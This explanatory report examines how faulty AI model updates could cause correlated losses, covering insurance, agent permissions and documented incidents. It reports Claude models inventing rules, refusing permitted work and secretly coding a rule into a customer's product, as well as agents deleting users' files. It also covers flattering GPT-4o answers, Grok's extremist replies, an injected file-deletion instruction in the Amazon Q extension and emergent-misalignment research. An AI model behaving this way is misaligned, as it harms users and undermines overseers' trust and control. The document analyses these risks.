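Trout and colleagues divide the accumulation risk of AI agents into three kinds. One is a **single point of failure**, a component that many customers depend on, such as a model provider, one of the three large cloud companies that together supply about 60% of the computing that agents run on, or a widely used application. For example, security researchers found a weakness that affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product and could have leaked customer records.

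With **correlation**, customers share no supplier, but one outside event raises losses for all of them. A court ruling that makes companies liable for their agents' mistakes would do this immediately, as would an attack that works on every company's models or a flaw in a common standard for connecting models to tools. Trout and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but that none has caused a major loss so far.

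**Systemic** risk arises from agents reacting to one another. The paper compares it to bank runs and to sudden market crashes caused by trading programs responding to each other's sales. In its mildest example, from 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the persona easier to bring out again. This loop formed without anyone designing it or any component failing.

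A pushed update is mainly a single point of failure, and Trout and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users. They also include the retirement of a widely used model, because it changes many businesses' risks at once. They add that a release can change those risks without being faulty. Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit unknown security holes in software, which made existing systems less safe even for people who had never used it. By contrast, the July 2024 file endangered only machines running CrowdStrike's sensor.

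Trout and colleagues give two reasons why a failure at one provider might stay contained. Providers run several model families, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider ready to take over. Both points are plausible but less certain than the report suggests. Models from one company can share serving software and filters, and OpenAI's image bug of September 2026 affected both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Trout and colleagues give no source for the claim about backups. Most of Wang's companies use several model families, but that doesn't mean they have a tested replacement. Trout and colleagues also note that developers set up backups at their own discretion, and suggest making them standard.

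They also point out that AI companies rebuild much of their technology every few months, so claims from a hidden flaw have less time to build up than asbestos claims had. This is true of a flaw in a model that the provider replaces, but frequent rebuilding also means more updates, each of which could introduce a new flaw.

### Who pays after a shared failure

The company that deployed the AI application usually bears the loss first. In a case that Trout and colleagues cite, Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot invented. The passenger would still have had a claim against the airline if a provider's overnight update had caused the error.

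The airline could try to recover the money from the provider, but software contracts commonly cap what a supplier owes. Delta Air Lines, which put its loss from the CrowdStrike crash at about $500 million, sued the company. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited its liability to the single-digit millions. In 2025, a Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead, including a claim of gross negligence, which such caps may not limit. An AI customer would have to argue that a change in how a model writes was negligent, even though the provider had warned in its terms that the model can make mistakes.

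Insurance might cover part of what remains. Kevin Kalinich, one of Trout's co-authors, works on cyber and AI risk at the insurance broker Aon. He told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose agent set wrong prices or gave wrong diagnoses, but not a provider's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses. The thousands of losses might total no more than the single large one, but insurers can spread a single loss among themselves and recover it from the premiums of customers who had no loss that year. When most customers claim at once for the same reason, there aren't enough of those premiums.

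A policy for professional mistakes or cyber incidents may cover an AI agent's error even if it doesn't mention AI, because nobody wrote a clause to exclude it. Insurers call this silent coverage. Trout and colleagues, citing Aon, say it made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. The insurers had collected no premium for it and could not see how much of it depended on one provider.

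Insurers have responded by excluding AI from some policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, issued optional wording, effective January 2026, that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed exclusions. American regulators have approved over 80% of such forms so far. A few specialist insurers sell AI policies with limits of up to $50 million, which Trout and colleagues consider ten to a hundred times too small for the largest users.

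Trout and colleagues generally want insurers to cover AI, but they advise excluding, for now, losses caused by failures at the company that provides the model, including outages, model defects and false statements the model generates. An insurer that follows this advice will cover a customer that sets up its own agent badly, but not one whose well-configured agent breaks after a provider's update. This is sensible for the insurer because customers can't control the provider, but it leaves those customers to bear the loss that most resembles July 2024. The lead author and two others work for a company that sells AI insurance and certification, so they stand to gain from wider cover, which makes their caution on this point more persuasive.

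The exclusion would be hard to apply. Someone has to show whether a wrong answer came from the provider's model or from the customer's instructions, and the records needed to settle this often don't exist. Insurers also have to decide how many events there were, because policies set limits per event. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. CrowdStrike's outage came from one file distributed over 78 minutes. An update that makes thousands of applications slightly worse over six weeks has no such clear boundaries, and courts might disagree on whether to treat it as a single cause or thousands of separate errors.

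### The CrowdStrike claims, and the missing AI estimate

The insurance bill for the July 2024 outage was small compared with these fears. Aon counted 70 claims from its clients, and 90% of them closed without payment. Parametrix estimated that the outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, and that insurers would likely cover only 10% to 20% of that.

The terms of these policies probably explain much of the difference. Business interruption cover normally starts after a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours, and the customer also bears a fixed deductible. A company that had its important machines running by the afternoon had nothing to claim, even if it lost a lot that morning.

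For short, visible outages, the evidence suggests that insurers overstate the danger of a shared failure. But the low payments are a poor measure of how much customers lost, and the same terms might work differently for an AI update. If a model keeps running and gives worse answers, business isn't interrupted, so the waiting period may never start. The customer would claim later, for bad advice or wrong payments, under a liability policy that has no waiting period. A few large errors would exceed the deductible, but many small ones might each fall below it, which would again leave the cost with customers.

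No one seems to have published a modelled loss for a faulty AI update. Trout and colleagues list such scenarios as future work and want them to include the largest probable loss and the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years, as Lloyd's of London already has for cyber attacks. A British parliamentary committee made a similar call in January 2026.

Trout and colleagues write that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars in output over five years if insurers withdrew cover and companies stopped adopting the technology. This is a guess at the worst case, and the two studies they cite for it are about cyber attacks.

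In 2014 Simon Ruffle and colleagues at the University of Cambridge imagined a database company whose software most large businesses used. In their scenario, an insider hides damaging code in a routine upgrade. Once customers install it, the code gradually corrupts their data, and they make decisions with wrong figures until someone finds the source. The researchers estimated that this would reduce world output by between $4.5 trillion and $15 trillion over five years. The estimate depends heavily on how long the errors go unnoticed, which the researchers had to assume.

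## What can a changed model do with the access it holds?

A faulty model update can reach thousands of applications and do little harm if those applications have little access. The insurer's claims tool returns a summary to a clerk. If the insurer connected it to a mailbox and a payment system, the same fault could make the tool send letters and money to the wrong people.

### Kernel access and agent permissions

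CrowdStrike's sensor had kernel access on every Windows machine that ran it, so the fault of July 2024 had the same effect everywhere.

An agent's access consists mostly of credentials, the passwords and digital keys its harness uses to log in to other systems. They may give access to a command line, a mailbox, a source code repository or a payment service. The customer decides which credentials to provide, so an update that is harmless at one company can cause damage at another.

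Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices, and an email asks it to send the next payment to a new bank account. Before an update, the model responded to such emails by requesting a tool that asks an employee to phone the supplier. After the update, it requests the payment instead. The harness confirms that the agent may use the payment tool and that the amount is under its limit. The bank then receives a properly authorised instruction and carries it out. No program reports an error, because permissions control which actions an agent can take, not whether it has a good reason to take them.

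The same credentials are less dangerous if a person has to approve each payment. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, define an agent's "level of autonomy" as the extent to which its designers intend it to work without its user. A company has to know both the access and the autonomy of its agents to estimate the damage a bad update could do.

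### How often agents act without approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a model's request to use a tool, such as a search or a command. Anthropic used Claude to classify each call from its context, including the system prompt and the conversation so far.

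About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These figures suggest that a bad update would usually meet some obstacle, but they are rough. When Anthropic's staff checked the classifications, they found that Claude sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the company treats its estimates of involvement as an upper bound. The estimates can also miss human review, because a customer may check an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic can't observe. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether an action was real. Some calls ordered financial trades that may have been simulated, and many of the riskiest-looking calls were probably security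 tests.

The 0.8% is also a share of calls, and an agent may make dozens of calls in one task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly and independently across calls, about 55% of tasks with 100 calls would include at least one. But they are probably concentrated in a smaller number of deployments, such as agents that write to customers all day. Anthropic could not measure this because it has no reliable way to link separate API calls into one session.

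Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. Sampling by call favours this work, since a programming agent may edit files hundreds of times while a booking agent finishes in three steps. Programmers can also test an agent's output before they release it, and they often keep earlier versions of their files. A result from programming may therefore understate the risk of using agents in finance or medicine.

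A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

Anthropic has more detailed data on Claude Code, its programming agent, because it can follow whole sessions. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic thinks users are moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the company sells the product and argues in the same study against rules that would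 require approval of every action.

Interrupting a model works only if someone is watching and can react before the damage is done. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people watch a screen for that long.

These turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that greater capability was not the only cause, and that users were gradually coming to trust the tool. If so, users are willing to leave the agent alone because of their experience with earlier versions, and that willingness probably carries over to a new version before they have used it.

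Other evidence on deployed agents is thinner. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in production tend to be simple and work under human supervision. Trout and colleagues cite another survey, in which only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Both can be true, because a firm can supervise a few simple agents without a written policy for them.

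### Two updates that reached customers' machines

A coding tool needs access to the programmer's files and command line, so a fault in the tool can damage the computer even if the model works perfectly. In March 2025, soon after Claude Code launched, users reported on GitHub that its automatic updater had made their workstations unstable and in some cases crashed them, according to Techzine's *Bug in Claude Code led to faltering hardware*.

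The harm depended on how the user had installed the program. Some had installed it as root, the administrator account on Linux and similar systems, which allowed the updater's faulty commands to alter directories that the operating system normally protects. Some users had to create what Techzine calls a rescue instance to repair the files.

Anthropic removed the commands and added a link to a troubleshooting guide. Anthropic's *Common installation issues* explains how to repair systems broken by changed permissions. The user restarts into recovery mode, opens a command line as root, restores the ownership and permissions of the system directories, and restarts again. The guide attributes such damage to commands that change system permissions and doesn't name the updater as a cause, so the evidence that the update caused it comes from users' reports. Techzine doesn't report how many machines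 were affected.

The faulty Claude Code update is the AI industry's closest small-scale parallel to the CrowdStrike outage. In both cases, a supplier's automatic update ran with high privileges and broke the operating system, and people had to repair the machines by hand. But CrowdStrike's sensor always had kernel access, whereas Claude Code had root access only where a user had granted it. Anthropic's guide recommends installing Claude Code in the user's own folder instead, where updates need no administrator rights.

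In April 2026, Claude Code version 2.1.120 crashed when users tried to resume an earlier session. Pingoru's *Claude Code v2.1.120 Crashes on Startup* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notice, records that the automatic updater would return affected users to the previous version at its next check. Anthropic marked the incident resolved after 50 minutes. The crash stopped only Claude Code, so computers stayed online and could receive the repair.

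In the other case, an attacker tampered with the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, an AI programming assistant. In July 2025 the attacker inserted text into the extension's source code that instructed an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* puts the extension's installations at nearly one million. Visual Studio Code is Microsoft's code editor.

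*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), published by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, attributes this to a digital key in AWS's build system that had broader permissions than it needed. The attacker used the key to add the text to the extension's public code, and AWS's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. AWS released that version on 17 July, according to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*. Security researchers raised the alarm on 23 July, and AWS published a clean version the next day.

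AWS concluded that the malicious code reached customers but could not run because of a syntax error, and said it changed nothing on any customer's system. The company withdrew version 1.84.0, but copies already installed kept the code until customers updated. The figure of one million covers the whole extension, so presumably fewer people received the tampered version.

AWS's own checks did not stop the release, so its customers were lucky. Without the error, the damage on each machine would have depended on whether the model followed the instruction and on what the programmer's credentials allowed it to delete. An administrator of a company's cloud account could have lost far more than a student.

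### The argument that a model update is worse

In both cases the fault was in the software around the model. In late 2024, the security specialist Bassill argued that a change to the model itself could be worse than CrowdStrike's faulty file. He was discussing AI security products, which judge whether activity on a company's network is an attack.

He wrote that a conventional security program matches activity against known patterns, whereas an AI product reaches a verdict, which can change after an update even when the evidence is the same. Engineers can usually find a faulty pattern within minutes, but they may need days to investigate a model's changed verdicts and may never fully explain them. He added that customers of a hosted model generally could not ask for the previous day's version.

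The last point is weaker now for companies that call an API directly, because many can specify a snapshot. It still applies to a company that buys a finished security product and lets the vendor choose the model. Bassill sells a product that runs on the customer's own hardware and stores earlier versions of its model, so his argument also favours his business.

He also claimed that a bad AI update would affect at least as much as a bad content update. That depends on what the product does with its verdict. If it writes a note for an analyst, a wrong verdict wastes the analyst's time or lets an attack go unnoticed. If it can lock accounts and disconnect computers automatically, an update that made it mistake ordinary logins for attacks could shut down offices whose machines were working normally. Staff would experience something very like the July 2024 outage, although the cause would be a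 change in the model's judgement.

A 2026 incident shows what a model can do with broad access after a version change, though it doesn't prove that the change was the cause. Lautier's *Claude Code vide le disque C d'un utilisateur, son NAS le sauve* describes an American mortgage seller who let Claude Code work overnight with its permission checks turned off. This had gone well since Opus 4.6. On the night of 6 October, with Opus 5.5, the agent ran a faulty command that emptied his main disk. He recovered 98% of the files from a nightly backup.

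In the other case, the provider's system made the switch. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a script to delete old temporary files. Anthropic's harness flagged the work as risky and switched the session to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, which wrote a test of the script's safeguards. The test correctly identified the home directory as off limits, but its clean-up step reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. Guillemot stopped the process too late, though he later recovered most of the data from other sources.

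Tom's Hardware suggests that the stronger model might have noticed the reused name. That is a guess, and agents make such mistakes without any change of model. In *The real AI security issue* (Scripting News, 2026), a programmer describes how Claude Code overwrote files shared by all his projects, which took his websites down. He doesn't connect this with an update. Showing that a new version was at fault would require comparing the rate of such accidents before and after the update, and a handful of stories doesn't provide those rates.

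An update can also change permissions. According to Anthropic's changelog, one release of Claude Code let add-ons called mods use tools without a prompt, even where the user's own rules required one. Rules that forbade an action outright still applied, as did an organisation's policies. In the same release, Anthropic moved subscribers who had saved Fable 5.1 as their model to the undated name "fable". Individuals were moved immediately, and business customers were moved once their organisation gave permission. In another release, Anthropic made messages from background tasks state that no person had given any input, to keep the agent from acting on an approval that nobody had given.

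Standard installations of Claude Code update themselves in the background, according to Anthropic's installation guide. A user who carefully set the rules one month may therefore have slightly different rules the next. CrowdStrike's content file had no comparable effect, because it gave the sensor no new access.

### Why most deployments would suffer less

Many dependent applications have no tools. They summarise, translate or answer questions, and a person decides what to do with the text. Such an application can still cause a loss, as Air Canada's chatbot did, but only if somebody believes the text and acts on it. Anthropic's sample consists only of tool calls, so it leaves these applications out, and irreversible actions would make up an even smaller share of everything the model does.

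Companies can also give agents narrow permissions. *Commit distance*, a newsletter from TinyFish, which sells agent software, describes the defaults of GitHub's cloud agent. The agent can propose a change to a project's code, but it cannot mark the proposal as ready or merge it into the main version. GitHub's automated workflows also won't run on the proposed change without approval. If a model update made the agent write worse code, the result would be many bad proposals, but administrators can switch these limits off.

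People who check an agent's work also limit the damage, but they may be less effective just after an update. A reviewer learns where a model tends to go wrong and looks there. A new version may make fewer mistakes overall but make them where the reviewer has stopped looking. Whether users caught the serious errors can't be determined from Anthropic's count of interruptions.

Replacing the reviewer with another agent can remove much of the protection. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models can share weaknesses, and that agents may reinforce each other's mistakes instead of judging independently. In their example, one agent processes new employees, another grants access to computer systems and a third sets up payroll. If all three use the same model, an update changes both the agent that makes a request and the agents that should question it.

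### Deployments that fit the CrowdStrike pattern

| Deployment | Possible effect of a faulty update | Main limit on the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that a clerk reads | Missing or wrong details | The clerk |
| Coding agent that proposes changes | Bad proposals and wasted time | Review before merging |
| Customer-service agent that sends refunds | Wrong payments and messages | Spending limits |
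| Coding agent with approvals turned off | Deletion of anything the user can delete | Backups |
| Security agent that can disconnect machines | Healthy machines cut off from the network | Caps on automatic actions, if any |
| Self-updating tool with administrator rights | A broken operating system | The number of users who granted those rights |

The self-updating tool most closely matches the July 2024 outage. The quality of the AI model is irrelevant, because any program that updates itself with administrator rights can cause this failure. The risk would become large-scale if companies installed an AI tool that way on every employee's computer.

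Security agents that act on their own verdicts come next. Companies buy them to respond faster than a person could, which is a reason not to require human approval for each action. They also cover many machines at once, as Falcon does, and a vendor may supply the same model to all its customers.

Unattended coding agents can do severe damage, but each has different tasks and access. A changed model might assemble a dangerous command in one session in ten thousand, which would cause scattered deletions over days or weeks instead of a simultaneous outage. The total could still be large because the tools are heavily used. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026 drew on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, and users now average 20 hours a week with the tool.

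The losses a customer-service agent could cause depend on how often the situation that triggers the error comes up. An update that made the model misread a rare kind of refund request would cause occasional losses at each company. If it misread every request that mentioned a date, thousands of companies could start paying the wrong people on the same morning. A cap on each payment would not stop an agent from repeatedly making small ones.

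## What has happened when an update changed how an AI model behaves?

Several AI providers have pushed updates that left a model running but made its answers worse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI have published accounts of the best-known cases. These accounts are the most detailed evidence available, though each company investigated its own mistake and chose what to disclose.

New weights caused only one of the four main incidents. In the other three, the company changed the serving software, the instructions or the harness, and the weights stayed the same.

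### New weights: flattery in ChatGPT, April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a retrained GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty model for about five days.

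OpenAI refines its models by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the training software scores them, and the weights shift to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement on their own, including new ways of using customer feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

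An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.7. If the main signal makes up 70% of the total and the thumbs signal makes up the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.63. Two teams each test a different change that lowers the main signal's share to 64%, and the honest answer still scores higher in both tests. If the company releases both changes, the share falls to 58% and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.642 to 0.632. Training then makes flattery more likely in every conversation.

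The thumbs buttons were risky to add because people often like agreement. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had already found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but OpenAI didn't publish how many of them talked to the new version. Both accounts describe a change to ChatGPT, so an application that called a dated GPT-4o snapshot through the API should have kept its old behaviour.

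Little harm has been documented for an update with such a large audience. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) recounts one unverified story, in which a Reddit user said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health, but neither of its accounts reports an injury. Some people may well have acted on bad encouragement that weekend, but it would be hard to distinguish them from people the earlier version had also advised badly.

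### Serving software: three bugs in Claude, August to September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the software and machines that run its Claude models. The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. Those requests got worse answers.

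At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work among its servers, which unintentionally caused more short requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even if the misrouting rate had stayed at 0.8%, someone who made 45 independent requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. But the errors were clustered because the system tended to send later messages in a conversation to the same server as the first, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

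Customers who bought Claude through a cloud company were much less affected. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs didn't affect either platform. Because different systems can deliver the same model, the share of companies using it is only an upper limit on the share a serving fault could affect.

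The second bug came from a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to its servers with TPUs, AI chips designed by Google. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

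Anthropic did not publish an error rate, but even if only one token in 10,000 were wrong, a programming task of 20,000 tokens would have an 86% chance of containing at least one error. However, Anthropic found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

The third bug's history was much like that of the CrowdStrike fault. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when temperature was zero, although the model should always choose that token at that setting. Different parts of the calculation rounded the probabilities differently and so ranked different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they deployed what they believed was a proper fix.

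The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. CrowdStrike's wildcards had similarly hidden a missing input for months, until a routine file needed it.

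Anthropic confirmed this third bug in its Haiku 3.5 model and reversed the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. It then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month, when the complaints became frequent and persistent. It deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished extending it to every platform on 18 September.

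### Instructions: extremist replies from Grok, May and July 2025

Grok is xAI's chatbot. Users of X, Musk's social network, can bring it into a public discussion by mentioning its account, so thousands of strangers may see a bad answer.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer, a technology newsletter, describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got an answer about South African farmers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes another user who got a similar reply after asking about a picture of a dog.

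Platformer reports that Grok's replies about "white genocide" stopped within a few hours, and according to Newsday they had apparently stopped spreading by the next day. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and restored the earlier prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers day and night.

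On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that the altered prompt told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives", and that this unintentionally affected its answers about the Holocaust. That is plausible, but the evidence for the prompt's wording came from Grok's own replies, which may be wrong, and xAI did not confirm the connection.

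The July incident began with a deliberate change. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, reported that xAI revised Grok's published instructions over the 4 July holiday weekend. The new instructions were to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described users' complaints about this version on the morning of 8 July.

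xAI made another change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when it updated the code that prepares X posts for Grok. The new code added a set of old instructions that xAI had retired. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation, in which the company blames three of the lines. They instructed Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. When a discussion already contained hate speech, Grok continued in the same style.

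After an update in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without any prompting. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes neo-Nazi accounts that goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and users who got it to write violent rape stories. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot that afternoon, after the update had been live for 16 hours. xAI said the language model was not at fault and no other service using its models was affected.

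xAI's explanation of the immediate cause is credible, because its engineers found the three lines by experimenting with the instructions. But it leaves out the deliberate edit of a few days earlier, which pushed Grok in the same direction. Tests by the *New York Times*, as The Decoder reported, found that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions asked. The shift was largest on government and the economy, while answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A few sentences in a prompt had affected many subjects, though not all of them.

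### Defaults and a harness bug: Claude Code, March to April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces two months of complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long on high that the program looked frozen. In Anthropic's tests medium reasoning was much faster and only slightly worse. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices showing how to change the setting, but most users stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

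The second change reached users on 26 March. A harness normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request, so that the model can see why it edited a file or ran a command. To save money, Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made the harness delete it again at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working without a record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

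The bug also made the provider's computers reprocess text that they would normally have kept for reuse. Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their paid allowance faster than expected. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

The deletion affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, but such sessions may not be rare. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, wrote that he had 11 of them open and probably spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

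The third change, on 16 April, was a new line in the system prompt, meant to make Anthropic's new Opus 4.7 less wordy. It set limits of 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

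Limiting how many words a model writes can reduce the quality of its code because the model uses the text between tool calls to work through the problem. If it writes down less of its plan, it has less to refer to at the next step. Anthropic had observed that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it better at hard problems.

The API was unaffected, so companies that had built their own harnesses were not affected. But the faults reached Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and the Claude Agent SDK, which other developers use to build agents on the same harness. Some applications that relied on the harness therefore got worse even though the model they specified had not changed. On 23 April Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers.

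### Cases from June to November 2026

Anthropic deliberately changed some answers when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) ("Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage users"). For two days, hidden restrictions applied to requests about building advanced language models. The system did not pass these requests to another model, which it normally does when it blocks something. Users saw no warning, so a customer who got a poor answer could not have told whether a restriction or a fault had caused it. Anthropic estimated that the restrictions affected about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It ended the practice on 10 June and later called it a mistake.

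This history made users suspicious in November, when several claimed Claude was sabotaging their work. The Ukrainian news report *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, from РБК-Україна, quotes a start-up founder who said Claude models tried to undermine AI research tasks at every stage. Another founder, who runs a dating company, said Claude had made up an ethical rule and secretly programmed his product to ignore users' preferences about skin tone.

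Edwin Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to do this. He said that during long tasks the model sometimes applies rules it made up so strictly that it refuses work it is allowed to do. He said models without the latest training changes, including Opus 5.5, also behave this way.

The update may still have made the problem more common. According to iXBT, Anthropic's system card (its published test report) for Mythos 5.2, which is built on the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, shows that it left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of medium and difficult programming sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions. These results support the users who said that Claude gave up too early, but they aren't evidence of intent. The apologies that some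 users got from Claude aren't evidence of intent either. Drew Breunig, another founder, pointed out that the model nearly always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was right.

OpenAI's October update to ChatGPT is unusual because the company published the drawbacks itself. On 29 October it gave people on the free plan and the low-priced Go plan a new version of GPT-6 Luna that gives shorter, less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the average answer in OpenAI's health tests shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. The new version made more factual errors than its three-week-old predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model.

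The updated model's score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 after an adjustment for length, and on the hardest questions it fell from 27.2 to 22.8. A mental-health score fell from 51.7 to 48.7. The declines were modest, and OpenAI evidently thought the change worthwhile, but people using the free version of ChatGPT got a model that was slightly less reliable on health questions overnight, without having asked for the change.

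### Why narrow training can change general behaviour

A model produces every answer from the same weights, so retraining one behavior can change others. Since 2025, researchers have shown how far these changes can spread.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the reply contained an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to people's interests. Some said AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

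The researchers repeated the training with requests that gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security. The effect largely disappeared, although the code was the same. It apparently depended on the kind of assistant that the examples implied, one that harms its users without telling them. A version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models.

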